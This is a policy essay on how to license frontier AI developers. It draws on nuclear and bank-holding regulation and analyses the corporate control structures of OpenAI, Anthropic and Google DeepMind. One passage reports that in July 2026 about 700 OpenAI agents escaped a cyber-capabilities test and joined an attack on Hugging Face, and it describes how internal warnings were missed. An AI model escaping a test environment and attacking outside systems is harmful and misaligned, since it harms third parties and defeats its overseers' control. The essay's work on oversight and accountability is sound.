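Several utilities often own an American nuclear plant together, while one company operates it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats every owner as a license holder responsible for complying with the license, even if the owner is only permitted to own a share. The operator also needs a license, even if it owns none of the plant.

The owners normally divide the costs by contract, in proportion to their shares. The NRC's *Final Policy Statement on the Restructuring and Economic Deregulation* (1997) accepts this, with an exception for "highly unusual situations" in which public health and safety would otherwise be at risk. If an owner defaults in such a situation, the NRC may consider imposing joint and several liability on the others, except those with very small shares. Each liable owner could then have to pay the whole amount.

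Suppose three utilities own 60%, 30% and 10% of a plant that will cost $1 billion to dismantle. If the 30% owner stops paying, the contracts leave $300 million uncovered. The NRC could try to collect that from the 60% owner. It's unclear whether it could also ask the 10% owner, because the NRC has never said how small a share has to be to qualify for the exception.

By 1997, three companies with substantial shares in nuclear plants had gone bankrupt. Public Service Company of New Hampshire and El Paso Electric kept paying their shares of the costs and recovered. Cajun Electric, a co-owner of the River Bend plant in Louisiana, was still in bankruptcy. Three cases are too few to show that contracts between owners will survive a bankruptcy, but the first two show that a bankrupt owner can keep paying.

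Six utilities with smaller ownership stakes objected to the policy. They asked the NRC to turn to the plant's operator first, and never to charge the other owners more than their contracts required. The NRC's *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, issued in 2000, rejected both requests. The NRC pointed out that an operator might own no part of the plant, and it wanted to keep its flexibility in an emergency. It added that an owner who paid extra could still sue the defaulting owner under their contract. It also replaced "liability" with "regulatory responsibility" to clarify that it meant duties under its regulations and the license.

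The NRC expects to use this power, if ever, mainly to cover the cost of dismantling a plant. If the owners could not afford to run a plant safely, the NRC would normally order a shutdown instead. An AI regulator could likewise stop a training run that ResearchCo could not afford to supervise. But somebody would still have to guard the weights or delete every copy, and compensate anyone the model had harmed.

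Dividing costs by contract makes more sense for the utilities than for Holdco's subsidiaries. The utilities are separate businesses, so each has a reason to bargain over its share. Holdco could write a contract that made ResearchCo responsible for 99% of the costs and ServeCo for 1%, and neither subsidiary could object. A joint AI license should therefore make each company responsible for all the costs if they have the same owner. The regulator could then collect from ServeCo, which has plenty of cash. Proportional shares would be fairer for unrelated companies.

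Even then, a joint license could cause confusion in an emergency. ComputeCo might wait for ResearchCo to stop a run while ResearchCo waited for the release committee to decide. An AI license should therefore name ResearchCo, the operator, as the company that must act in an emergency, and require the others to obey it. The NRC had good reasons not to put the operator first, but those reasons concerned collecting money.

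### The operating company with an approved parent

The most complete American model for an approved parent is the FDIC's rule for companies that own industrial loan companies without Fed supervision. Under the current requirements, set out in *Written agreement* and the sections that follow it, such a parent must sign an agreement with both the FDIC and its bank before the bank can become its subsidiary. The FDIC can also require an individual controlling shareholder to sign. If one founder controlled Holdco, an AI regulator could use the same power to bind the founder personally.

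Besides maintaining the bank's capital, the FDIC (2023) says, the parent must list all its subsidiaries every year and let examiners inspect each one. It may have to back its promise of capital by pledging assets or getting a letter of credit from another institution. The FDIC can also demand a plan for selling or closing the bank in an orderly way if it gets into trouble.

Other provisions protect the bank's independence. The parent cannot fill half or more of the seats on the bank's board. The bank needs the FDIC's written approval to buy important services from the parent or another subsidiary, or to hire a senior executive who has been associated with an affiliate in the past three years. Under the same rule at Holdco, ResearchCo would need approval to use ComputeCo's machines or to have the chief executive also serve as its president.

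The limit on board seats is weaker than it looks. On a board of seven, Holdco could appoint three of its own people, but as the sole shareholder it would also choose the other four. The FDIC has to approve new directors only during the first three years. After that, Holdco could replace a director who kept voting to delay releases. An AI regulator should keep its approval power for as long as the license lasts and require Holdco to explain any dismissal.

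This arrangement can also fail if the parent treats its agreement as a formality and the regulator looks only at ResearchCo. Even so, it is the best of the five choices for Holdco, because it places the duty to act on the company whose engineers can act and gives the regulator a claim on the company with the money. If the furniture maker were large, Holdco could also create MidCo and make it the approved parent, with Holdco promising only to fund MidCo and stay out of its decisions.

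### Model conditions for the parent

A regulator could start from the following text. "Group" means Holdco and every company it controls.

1. Safety decisions. The Parent shall not prevent, delay or punish a decision by the License Holder to test, secure, pause or withhold a frontier model. The Parent may require more caution than the License Holder has chosen, but never less.
2. Records. On request, the Parent shall promptly give the Regulator any record in the Group that concerns the training, storage, use or release of a frontier model. It shall also make the relevant staff available for interviews.
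3. Halting work. The License Holder may order any company in the Group to stop training, running or copying a frontier model. The Parent shall make sure that each company obeys immediately, and that the License Holder has the technical means to enforce the order.
4. Jurisdiction. The Parent consents to the jurisdiction of the Regulator and the federal courts in any matter concerning the license. It shall keep an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.
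5. Money. The Parent shall give the License Holder enough money to meet its safety duties and pay any penalty or compensation it owes, up to the amount stated in the license. It shall secure that amount with a letter of credit.

The condition on safety decisions comes from British nuclear practice. ONR expects a license holder to be free of "undue interference" from its parent and to have adequate funds. People would argue over what counts as "undue", so the draft lets Holdco interfere only to add caution. Holdco could order an extra month of testing but could not cancel a test. Because of Bestfoods, the AI law should also say that ordering more caution does not by itself make the parent liable as an operator.

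Holdco could get around this condition by cutting ResearchCo's budget so far that it can't afford to run a test, without ever mentioning the test. This is one reason for the fifth condition. The chief executive could also cancel a test and claim to be acting as ResearchCo's president. To prevent that, the regulator should require that someone with no job at Holdco make ResearchCo's final safety decisions.

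The power to halt work must cover the whole group, because ServeCo runs its own copy of the model and ComputeCo could rent machines to a different subsidiary. A promise from Holdco may not give ResearchCo authority over its sister companies, so each of them should sign a short contract agreeing to obey ResearchCo. Similarly, the EU requires a subsidiary bank to have legal authority when it takes responsibility for a group under Article 21a. The regulator should test the arrangement by having ResearchCo cut off ServeCo's copy in a drill.

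Consent to jurisdiction matters most if Holdco is foreign, since American courts do not normally gain power over a foreign parent just because it owns an American subsidiary. The FDIC will not process an application for deposit insurance from a foreign bank's American branch or subsidiary until the bank has given written commitments, consented to US jurisdiction and named an agent. An AI regulator should also wait for Holdco's signed consent before reviewing the application, while Holdco still wants the license. A judgment against Holdco might still be hard to collect in Singapore, so the letter of credit should come from a bank in the United States.

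The law should attach separate penalties to each condition. If the only penalty were revoking ResearchCo's license, the regulator might hesitate to use it when Holdco was two days late with some records.

### Whose managers the regulator should vet

Vetting means checking whether people are competent and honest enough for their jobs. The regulator should start with whoever can approve, change or stop the licensed work, and then add the directors who can dismiss them:

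| License holder | People to vet |
|---|---|
| ResearchCo alone | ResearchCo's directors, its president, and its heads of training, safety and security |
| Holdco alone | Holdco's directors and senior executives, and the same managers at ResearchCo |
| MidCo | MidCo's directors and senior executives, the same managers at ResearchCo, and any Holdco executive who can give MidCo orders |
| Joint license | The directors and senior managers of all four companies |
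| ResearchCo with Holdco as approved parent | Everyone on the list for ResearchCo alone, plus Holdco's directors, chief executive and any controlling shareholder |

If ResearchCo alone holds the license, the regulator can vet Holdco's chief executive only because that person is also ResearchCo's president. The chief executive could avoid vetting by resigning as president, and could still approve training runs from Holdco. Under any of the five choices, the regulator should therefore also vet everyone on the committee that decides on releases, whichever company employs them.

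The checks need not be equally demanding. ResearchCo's head of safety should have to show technical knowledge. A Holdco director with a background in furniture should not have to, but the regulator could check that director for past fraud, serious regulatory violations and conflicts of interest.

ONR prefers a license holder to employ its core safety staff directly but accepts people on loan from a parent if the license holder can justify the balance between the two. ResearchCo could borrow a security engineer from Holdco on similar terms, if the engineer took orders only from ResearchCo.

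Vetting happens before anything has gone wrong, so it works better when combined with personal consequences afterward. In Britain, prosecutors can charge a director or manager if the company commits a health and safety offense with that person's consent or connivance, or through their neglect. A court can also disqualify a convicted person from serving as a company director. An AI law with similar rules would give ResearchCo's directors a personal reason to resist pressure from Holdco.

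### Does binding the parent deter investment?

Companies may object that investors will avoid AI if owning a lab exposes the rest of their business to a regulator. Industrial loan companies provide some evidence on this, since their owners have included retailers and manufacturers such as Target and Harley-Davidson. According to the FDIC's *Parent Companies of Industrial Banks and Industrial Loan Companies* (2021), the number of industrial loan companies fell from 58 in January 2007 to 23 in September 2020, while their total assets barely changed, from $177 billion to $173 billion.

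The FDIC's rule on parents can't have caused that fall, because it took effect in April 2021. The FDIC attributes the decline to mergers, conversions into ordinary banks, voluntary closures, two failures, and periods when it or Congress had stopped new approvals. In March 2020, before adopting the rule, the FDIC approved two new banks whose parents had both signed agreements like the ones it now requires. Another eight applicants had withdrawn since 2017, but they could have had many reasons, so the record doesn't show how many owners such agreements deterred.

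The industry has since defended the rule. Headlee, Pignanelli and Gurgevich, representing trade groups for industrial banks, describe the banks' relationships with their parents as "well regulated" under the existing framework. The groups have an interest in avoiding stricter rules, such as the criteria the FDIC proposed in August 2024 and later withdrew. Still, they would probably not praise the current rule if it were driving their members out of business.

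Nuclear owners also warned that joint responsibility would make it harder to raise capital. The NRC replied that investor-owned utilities used much the same capital markets and had not raised this concern. Their silence is weak evidence, because those utilities opposed the petition for their own reasons, including that it would have shifted costs to operators.

The burden on Holdco depends mostly on how much money it must promise. An unlimited promise would put the furniture maker's value at risk and could well deter lenders, so the draft condition caps the promise. Suppose the cap is $500 million and a bank charges 1% a year for the letter of credit. Holdco would pay $5 million a year, compared with the group's annual AI spending of about $3.5 billion. A less creditworthy parent would pay more, and the bank might demand collateral.

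The conditions would require little from the furniture maker. It would have to hand over records only if it used or stored a frontier model, and the regulator would have no say over its factories, prices or staff. People who own a few shares in Holdco would have no new duties, because they don't control it.

Some investors would still stay away. A parent that had planned to let ResearchCo go bankrupt after an accident would find the investment less attractive, because it would have to pay up to $500 million of the cost. Deterring that plan is one reason to bind the parent.

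## A lab under a nonprofit or a trust: OpenAI and Anthropic

A regulator can identify Holdco as a parent from ownership alone, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a majority owner. At OpenAI, a nonprofit with about a quarter of the shares appoints all of the company's directors. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake chooses most of the directors.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the companies below it

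OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In October 2025 it completed a recapitalization, a rearrangement of who owns which shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit is OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. Both organizations share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity.

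When the deal closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. Any shares the Group has issued since then would have diluted those stakes. The Foundation also has a warrant, which will give it more shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. But it controls the Group through a special class of stock, Class N, which lets it appoint every director and replace them at any time.

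A 50% ownership test would therefore treat OpenAI as having no parent. A test based only on 25% ownership might do worse. If new shares made up 5% of the enlarged total, the Foundation would drop to 24.7% and Microsoft to about 25.7%, so the test would cover Microsoft but not the Foundation. The bank test avoids this because it also counts anyone who controls the election of most directors.

The operating companies are less visible. In 2025, the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee the business, then legally named OpenAI, Inc., made an agreement with California. A deputy general counsel of one of the operating companies, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, signed it on the nonprofit's behalf.

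OpenAI's customer terms and safety documents do not show which company does the licensed work. Its terms for most of Europe name an Irish subsidiary, which identifies the company that deals with customers there but not the one that trains the models. Its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of the restructuring, points out that the framework does not reflect that there are two OpenAI entities, the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation.

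In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The critics consider it weaker than the older framework, partly because it mostly covers models that outsiders can use, while the older one also covers models OpenAI uses internally. A regulator should ask which legal entity adopted each framework and which one signed the EU code, then compare the answers with its inventory.

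Since the recapitalization, two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, have joined both of OpenAI's boards. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and became a non-voting observer at the Group. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and the critics want it to confirm that the Foundation would keep its powers.

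### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI had first proposed to remove the nonprofit from overseeing the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan because they supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes. Both let a revised plan go ahead on similar conditions. The main ones in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are these:

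- The Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the Group's directors for as long as it holds the Class N stock.
- On safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation but oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI. It can halt a release even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
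- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the Group's, whose meetings he can attend as an observer.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the Group's mission or a weakening of its Class N rights.

The usual law for public benefit corporations lets directors balance the public purpose against profit. The condition on OpenAI's directors is stricter because it bars them from doing so on safety.

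The committee's authority over the Group comes partly from a contract between the Group and the Foundation, which gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security. The Group is not a party to the memorandum, so if it ignored the committee, California's claim would most likely be against the Foundation. The Foundation would then have to enforce the contract or replace the Group's directors.

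A license that named only the Group would not cover this committee. The regulator could order the Group to explain why it had released a model, but the people who reviewed the release and could have stopped it would belong to a different legal entity.

### How the committee has used its power

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release a model after an internal safety group gives its advice. The Foundation's committee can then intervene. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for information had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has real power, although it comes from the committee's own chair and leaves out when and why the delays happened.

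The committee's record on unreleased models is less clear. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents had escaped from a test of OpenAI's cyber capabilities. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that the test did not have to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

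The committee's mandate covers development as well as release, so it could arguably have intervened. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the warnings. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The Foundation could give it staff without anyone's permission. The memorandum obliges the Group to supply the Foundation with reasonable staff and services free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two about how much the Foundation needs.

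### Three ways to license OpenAI

A license for the Group alone would cover the company whose directors must put safety first and which is bound by the committee's contract. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so the regulator could question them there. But it could not demand the committee's own records. The Foundation could also replace the Group's directors soon after the regulator had spent months vetting them. And if the Foundation and the Group agreed to weaken the committee's contract, they would have to tell California but not the regulator.

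Licensing both would solve those problems but create others. The Foundation does not train models, and as of September 2026 it had no chief executive. As a joint license holder, it would share responsibility for penalties, so a fine for the Group's misconduct could take money from medical research. The threat of revoking the Foundation's license would also be weak, because the Foundation would still own its Class N stock and could still appoint the Group's board.

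The best of the three options is to license the Group and make the Foundation an approved parent, but the conditions drafted for Holdco need changes. Those conditions assume that the parent has the money. At OpenAI the business earns the revenue, and most of the Foundation's wealth is its shares in the Group, which the critics value at close to $200 billion. They would fall in value after a serious accident, just when victims needed compensation. The Group should therefore provide the letter of credit itself.

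The Foundation's agreement could concentrate on oversight. The Foundation would have to:

- give the committee its own technical staff
- tell the committee about serious incidents within a day, including those in training and testing
- open the committee's records to the regulator
- get the regulator's approval for new directors and for any change to the committee's powers.

The rule that a parent may demand more caution but never less suits the Foundation well, since the committee already works that way.

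Protection from liability under Bestfoods would matter even more to the Foundation than to Holdco, because Kolter and Christiano serve only on the Foundation's board. A court therefore could not presume that they act for the Group when they deal with the Group's safety.

If the inventory showed that OpenAI OpCo trains the models, the regulator should name OpCo on the license and also bind the Group and the Foundation above it. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act's July definition of "affiliate" would have OpCo measured together with the Foundation but not with the Group, which sits between them. Assuming that the Group owns OpCo directly, the Foundation controls OpCo through an intermediary and so counts as its affiliate, while the Group has no intermediary and may not count.

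### When the regulator and an attorney general disagree

OpenAI could usually satisfy everyone by taking the most cautious course. A license permits a release but does not require one, so the Group would wait if the regulator approved a model but the committee halted it. It would also wait if the committee cleared a model but the regulator blocked it.

Conflicts are more likely over changes of control. Suppose the regulator found the Foundation unfit and ordered it to give up control of the Group within a week. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to such a change, so it could not comply with both the order and the notice requirement. A dispute could also arise if the regulator tried to collect the Group's fine from the Foundation. California's attorney general, who is responsible for protecting charitable assets, might ask a court to stop the payment.

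An order to release a model would be harder still. If the regulator told the Group to immediately replace a vulnerable model with a patched one, but the committee thought the patch needed more testing, the Group would have to disobey one of them.

A valid federal order normally overrides a conflicting duty under state law, but OpenAI might spend weeks in court arguing whether the order was valid. Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, while a dispute about a federal license would probably go to a federal court. The two courts could interpret "safety and security" differently, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

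Delaware's and California's terms already differ slightly. Delaware asked for at least two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano is the second. California asked for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) besides the committee's chair. "Current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not.

Congress could prevent most of these conflicts with a few sentences. The regulator's emergency orders would take effect at once, and the Foundation would notify the attorneys general afterward. Outside emergencies, the regulator would have to consult both attorneys general before it ordered a change of control or claimed charitable assets. The law could also let the states demand more caution than the license does, but not less.

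### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit parent. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects and removes most of its directors. Anthropic became a publicly traded company in November 2026, selling shares at $83 each, and Anthropic (2026) announced the closing of the sale on November 20. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed three days earlier, describes five classes of shares:

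| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, at one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing most directors | None |
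| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Amazon and Google are among the holders of Anthropic's Class N stock, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That stock has almost no votes, whereas OpenAI's Class N stock controls the company, so a regulator has to check what rights each class carries.

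The trust chooses four of the seven directors. The founders' company has enough votes to choose the other three and to decide nearly everything else that goes to shareholders. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, their company's share follows the Class A holders' vote. The share disappears once the company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

Even with four seats, the trust can lose its majority if it leaves one empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, counted three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders in October 2026, before the sale, with one of the trust's seats vacant. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust was also one trustee short that month, so a regulator should set a deadline for filling vacancies among the trustees as well as on the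 board.

The trust also influences decisions about models only indirectly. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a reading of the original filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company through the directors they choose and the advice they give. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, has a committee that can halt a particular release. An inventory limited to who can stop a run or block a release would include the Foundation but probably miss the trust.

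### Which tests find the trust

A test based on how much of a company someone owns would miss the trust, which holds one share with no right to profits. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. A test based on general shareholder votes would also miss the trust, because its Class T share carries no such votes. That test would identify the founders' company, which has 50.1% of those votes, and a regulator might look no further.

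New York's disclosure rule, which has a 50% cutoff for publicly traded developers, might not cover the trust or the founders' company, since neither has a financial stake. Disclosure of the founders' company would depend on whether New York counts votes as ownership.

The bank test works much better. The trust meets two of the test's conditions, because it holds all of one class of voting shares, Class T, and elects most of the directors. The founders' company meets the share condition because it holds all of Class F. If a legislator shortened "any class of voting shares" to "the company's votes", the trust would meet only the condition on electing directors.

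A licensing law also has to make clear that a trust can be a controller. Many trusts are not legal entities, so the trustees sign contracts and answer lawsuits as trustees. The Bank Holding Company Act counts a trust as a company unless its terms require it to end within a certain period, such as 25 years. An AI law could do the same, and the regulator should write any agreement to bind future trustees as well as current ones. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so without such a clause the agreement might need new signatures every year.

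### Who would sign at Anthropic

If the inventory showed that Anthropic, PBC trains its own models, that company should hold the license. The regulator would then approve both the trust and the founders' company as controllers, because approving only one would leave part of the board or most shareholder decisions outside the license.

Neither controller should have to promise money, since neither has any claim on Anthropic's profits. The trust would mainly have to fill empty seats, submit new trustees and directors for vetting, and tell the regulator if it removes a director over a safety decision. The founders would promise not to use their votes to obstruct safety decisions. The regulator would already vet Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei as executives and directors, but it should also vet the other five founders.

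The regulator would also need to know who can overrule the trust. Before the share sale, large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust's arrangements, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute. Critics had long suspected that this made the trust powerless, and AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made that argument before the details were public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees join them. If the regulator's approval assumed that the trust would stay in place, one vote could make that approval obsolete. The license should require advance notice of any change to the trust's powers and let the regulator reconsider its approval.

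### Do these structures protect safety?

Supporters argue that a company is more likely to put safety ahead of profit if the people who choose its directors don't gain from its profits. In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg find that Anthropic's trust fits this description better than OpenAI's Foundation. The trust's only role is governance, while the Foundation now also owns ordinary shares, so OpenAI can justify a controversial military contract by the charitable work it would fund. They wrote in April, before the founders received their 50.1%, which gives people with large financial stakes more power over Anthropic than the trust alone would suggest.

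Critics reply that divided power makes it hard to tell who is responsible. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified about two formal delays, which weakens that claim. At Anthropic, it is unclear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit mandate to refer that decision to the board.

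OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best-known test of such a structure. On November 17 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, trace what happened next. Within a day, investors and employees were pressing the board to take him back. On November 20 Microsoft announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI lab there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. By November 22 Altman was chief executive again, and only one of the directors who had fired him, Adam D'Angelo, was still on the board.

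The board had undisputed legal power over the company, but its firing of the chief executive lasted less than a week. That supports the critics, because OpenAI's staff, investors and main business partner had more influence than the structure gave them. However, an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the firing. So the crisis is better evidence of how hard it is for a nonprofit to remove a popular chief executive than of whether it could delay a dangerous model. A delay hurts employees much less than losing their chief executive and perhaps the value of their shares, which may be why Kolter's committee met no resistance.

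Fan and Nguyen would require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its own board. This would help a regulator because the committee would belong to the license holder. But OpenAI would have to move its committee from the Foundation to the Group, and the attorneys general insisted on keeping it out of the company that answers to investors. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Binding the Foundation as an approved parent would let the committee stay at the Foundation and still give the regulator access to it.

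A license might also have changed the bargaining in 2023. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft was ready to hire them and let them continue their work. If training a frontier model had required a license, Microsoft's new lab would have needed one before it could start, and the regulator could have asked why OpenAI's board had lost confidence in Sam Altman, who would run the lab.

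## A lab inside a large company: Google DeepMind and Alphabet

OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to license because several bodies share power over each company. Google DeepMind has one owner, the publicly traded company Alphabet, but it poses a more basic problem because it is a lab rather than a legal entity. Several Alphabet companies appear to share its staff and property. If a regulator issued a license to "Google DeepMind" and later fined the holder, Alphabet's lawyers could reasonably ask which company had to pay.

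### The companies behind the name

The obvious candidate to hold the license is DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company that dates from 2010, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*. Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google combined DeepMind's teams with Google Brain, its own AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. The British company did not grow correspondingly. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 states that the change "had no impact on the operations of the company".

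DeepMind Technologies took in £1,325 million that year, all from selling research to other Alphabet companies. It has no direct employees. Other Alphabet companies employ its workforce and billed it £1,012 million for staff and related costs. Its only physical assets were furniture and fixtures worth £176,000, so any chips it uses belong to someone else. Neither of its two directors was Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind.

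The company is much richer than ResearchCo, with net assets of £556 million, but other Alphabet companies owe it £459 million, so a regulator collecting a large fine would depend on them to pay their debts. Google LLC, the group's main operating company, has promised in writing to support DeepMind Technologies for at least a year from July 2025, so that it can pay its creditors. A regulator granting a license would need a promise that lasts longer and that it can enforce.

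The best public clue to who employs the London staff comes from a union dispute. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Google UK had received a request to recognize two unions for the lab's British employees. In November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to let about 1,000 staff vote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) names Google UK Limited as the employer in an earlier case involving the same unions, though it may have concerned other staff.

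Google UK would still be a poor license holder. It had 7,029 employees in 2024, according to City AM, so most of them probably work on other things. Its board consists of a financial controller and a legal director, according to Google UK's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*.

Google LLC or another American company probably owns the weights of Google DeepMind's models. DeepMind Technologies, the British company, does research under contract for a fee, and the customer usually owns the results of such work. Gleanmark's *DEEPMIND Trademark* lists Google LLC as the owner of the name. IPQwery's *DeepMind Technologies Limited* lists a June 2025 patent application owned by both DeepMind Technologies and an American company, GDM Holding LLC, but patents cover inventions, and a different company could own the weights. DeepMind Technologies' balance sheet lists no models, but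 this proves little, because the company records research as a yearly expense rather than an asset.

The regulator would therefore start with at least six companies:

| Company | Country | Known or likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet Inc. | US | Top parent of the whole group |
| Google LLC | US | Main operating company, owner of the DeepMind trademark |
| GDM Holding LLC | US | Co-owner of recent patent applications |
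| DeepMind Holdings Limited | UK | Direct parent of DeepMind Technologies |
| DeepMind Technologies Limited | UK | Sells research to other Alphabet companies |
| Google UK Limited | UK | Probably employs the London staff |

### Taking the inventory

Public documents answer only some of the six questions in the inventory:

| Question | Public evidence | What the regulator still needs |
|---|---|---|
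| Who approves a training run? | None that names a company | Written delegations of authority, the plan allocating computing power |
| Who employs the staff? | Probably Google UK in London and Google LLC in the US | Payroll records |
| Who provides computing power? | Alphabet manages its data centers centrally | The owner of the chips, and who assigns them |
| Who holds the weights? | Only indirect evidence from patents and contracts | Intellectual property agreements, encryption key records |
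| Who decides on release? | An internal governance body | The employer of each member |
| Who can stop a run? | None | A drill |

Alphabet says in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025, that "we have centralized" some AI research, including the development of frontier models, and it reports the cost under "Alphabet-level activities". These phrases don't establish that Alphabet Inc. itself trains the models, because "we" in the report includes all of Alphabet's subsidiaries and "Alphabet-level" is an accounting category. The engineers could all work for Google LLC, and both phrases would still be accurate.

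The lab's safety documents have the same weakness. According to the summary site ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an internal body to approve a safety case (a documented argument that a model is safe enough) before wide release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have separate frameworks for legal compliance but Google DeepMind has not introduced one. As at OpenAI, the regulator would have to ask which company adopted the framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five large developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide.

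Other sources also use brand names. Model cards, the short documents that describe each Gemini model, refer to Google's chips and products. The European Commission lists "Google" as a signatory of the EU code of practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, names Google as a developer that the California and EU rules cover.

Google LLC best fits the legal tests. It is probably the "provider" under EU law if it buys research from DeepMind Technologies and sells Gemini under its own name. California's test depends on who "trained" the model, which is probably Google LLC if it employs the American engineers and runs the machines. But Google UK could be said to have trained part of the model through the engineers it employs in London.

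The FCC's factors also count against giving the license to DeepMind Technologies. Its managers report on research and compliance to Alphabet's board, and its own directors then receive the same information, according to DeepMind Technologies' *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*. At Google UK, managers report to the company's own directors, and to Alphabet's board only "as appropriate". This suggests that the important decisions about DeepMind's research are made well above the British company.

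### Google LLC or Alphabet

If the inventory confirms these guesses, Google LLC should hold the license. It could give orders to the engineers and control the machines, and it has enough money to pay any likely penalty. American courts can reach it easily. The main difficulty is that it also runs Search, YouTube and Android. The license would have to limit the regulator's powers to frontier models and the systems that store or run them. Otherwise, the regulator could end up reviewing unrelated matters, such as how YouTube pays its video makers.

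Licensing Alphabet would extend the duties to its businesses outside Google, which it calls Other Bets. These include Waymo (driverless taxis) and Isomorphic Labs (AI drug discovery). The wider coverage would help if Isomorphic trained its own frontier model. But Alphabet's board has to divide its attention between AI and other businesses, like the board of a Holdco that also owns a furniture maker.

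The better arrangement is to license Google LLC and make Alphabet an approved parent. Alphabet would promise to give the regulator records from any subsidiary and to stop Isomorphic or Waymo from training a frontier model without a license. DeepMind Technologies, Google UK and GDM Holding would each sign a contract to obey Google LLC's safety orders.

Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, so he could get around a promise by Alphabet not to interfere, just as Holdco's chief executive could. The license should therefore give the final say on safety to a named Google executive with no job at Alphabet, and let Pichai overrule that executive only to require more caution.

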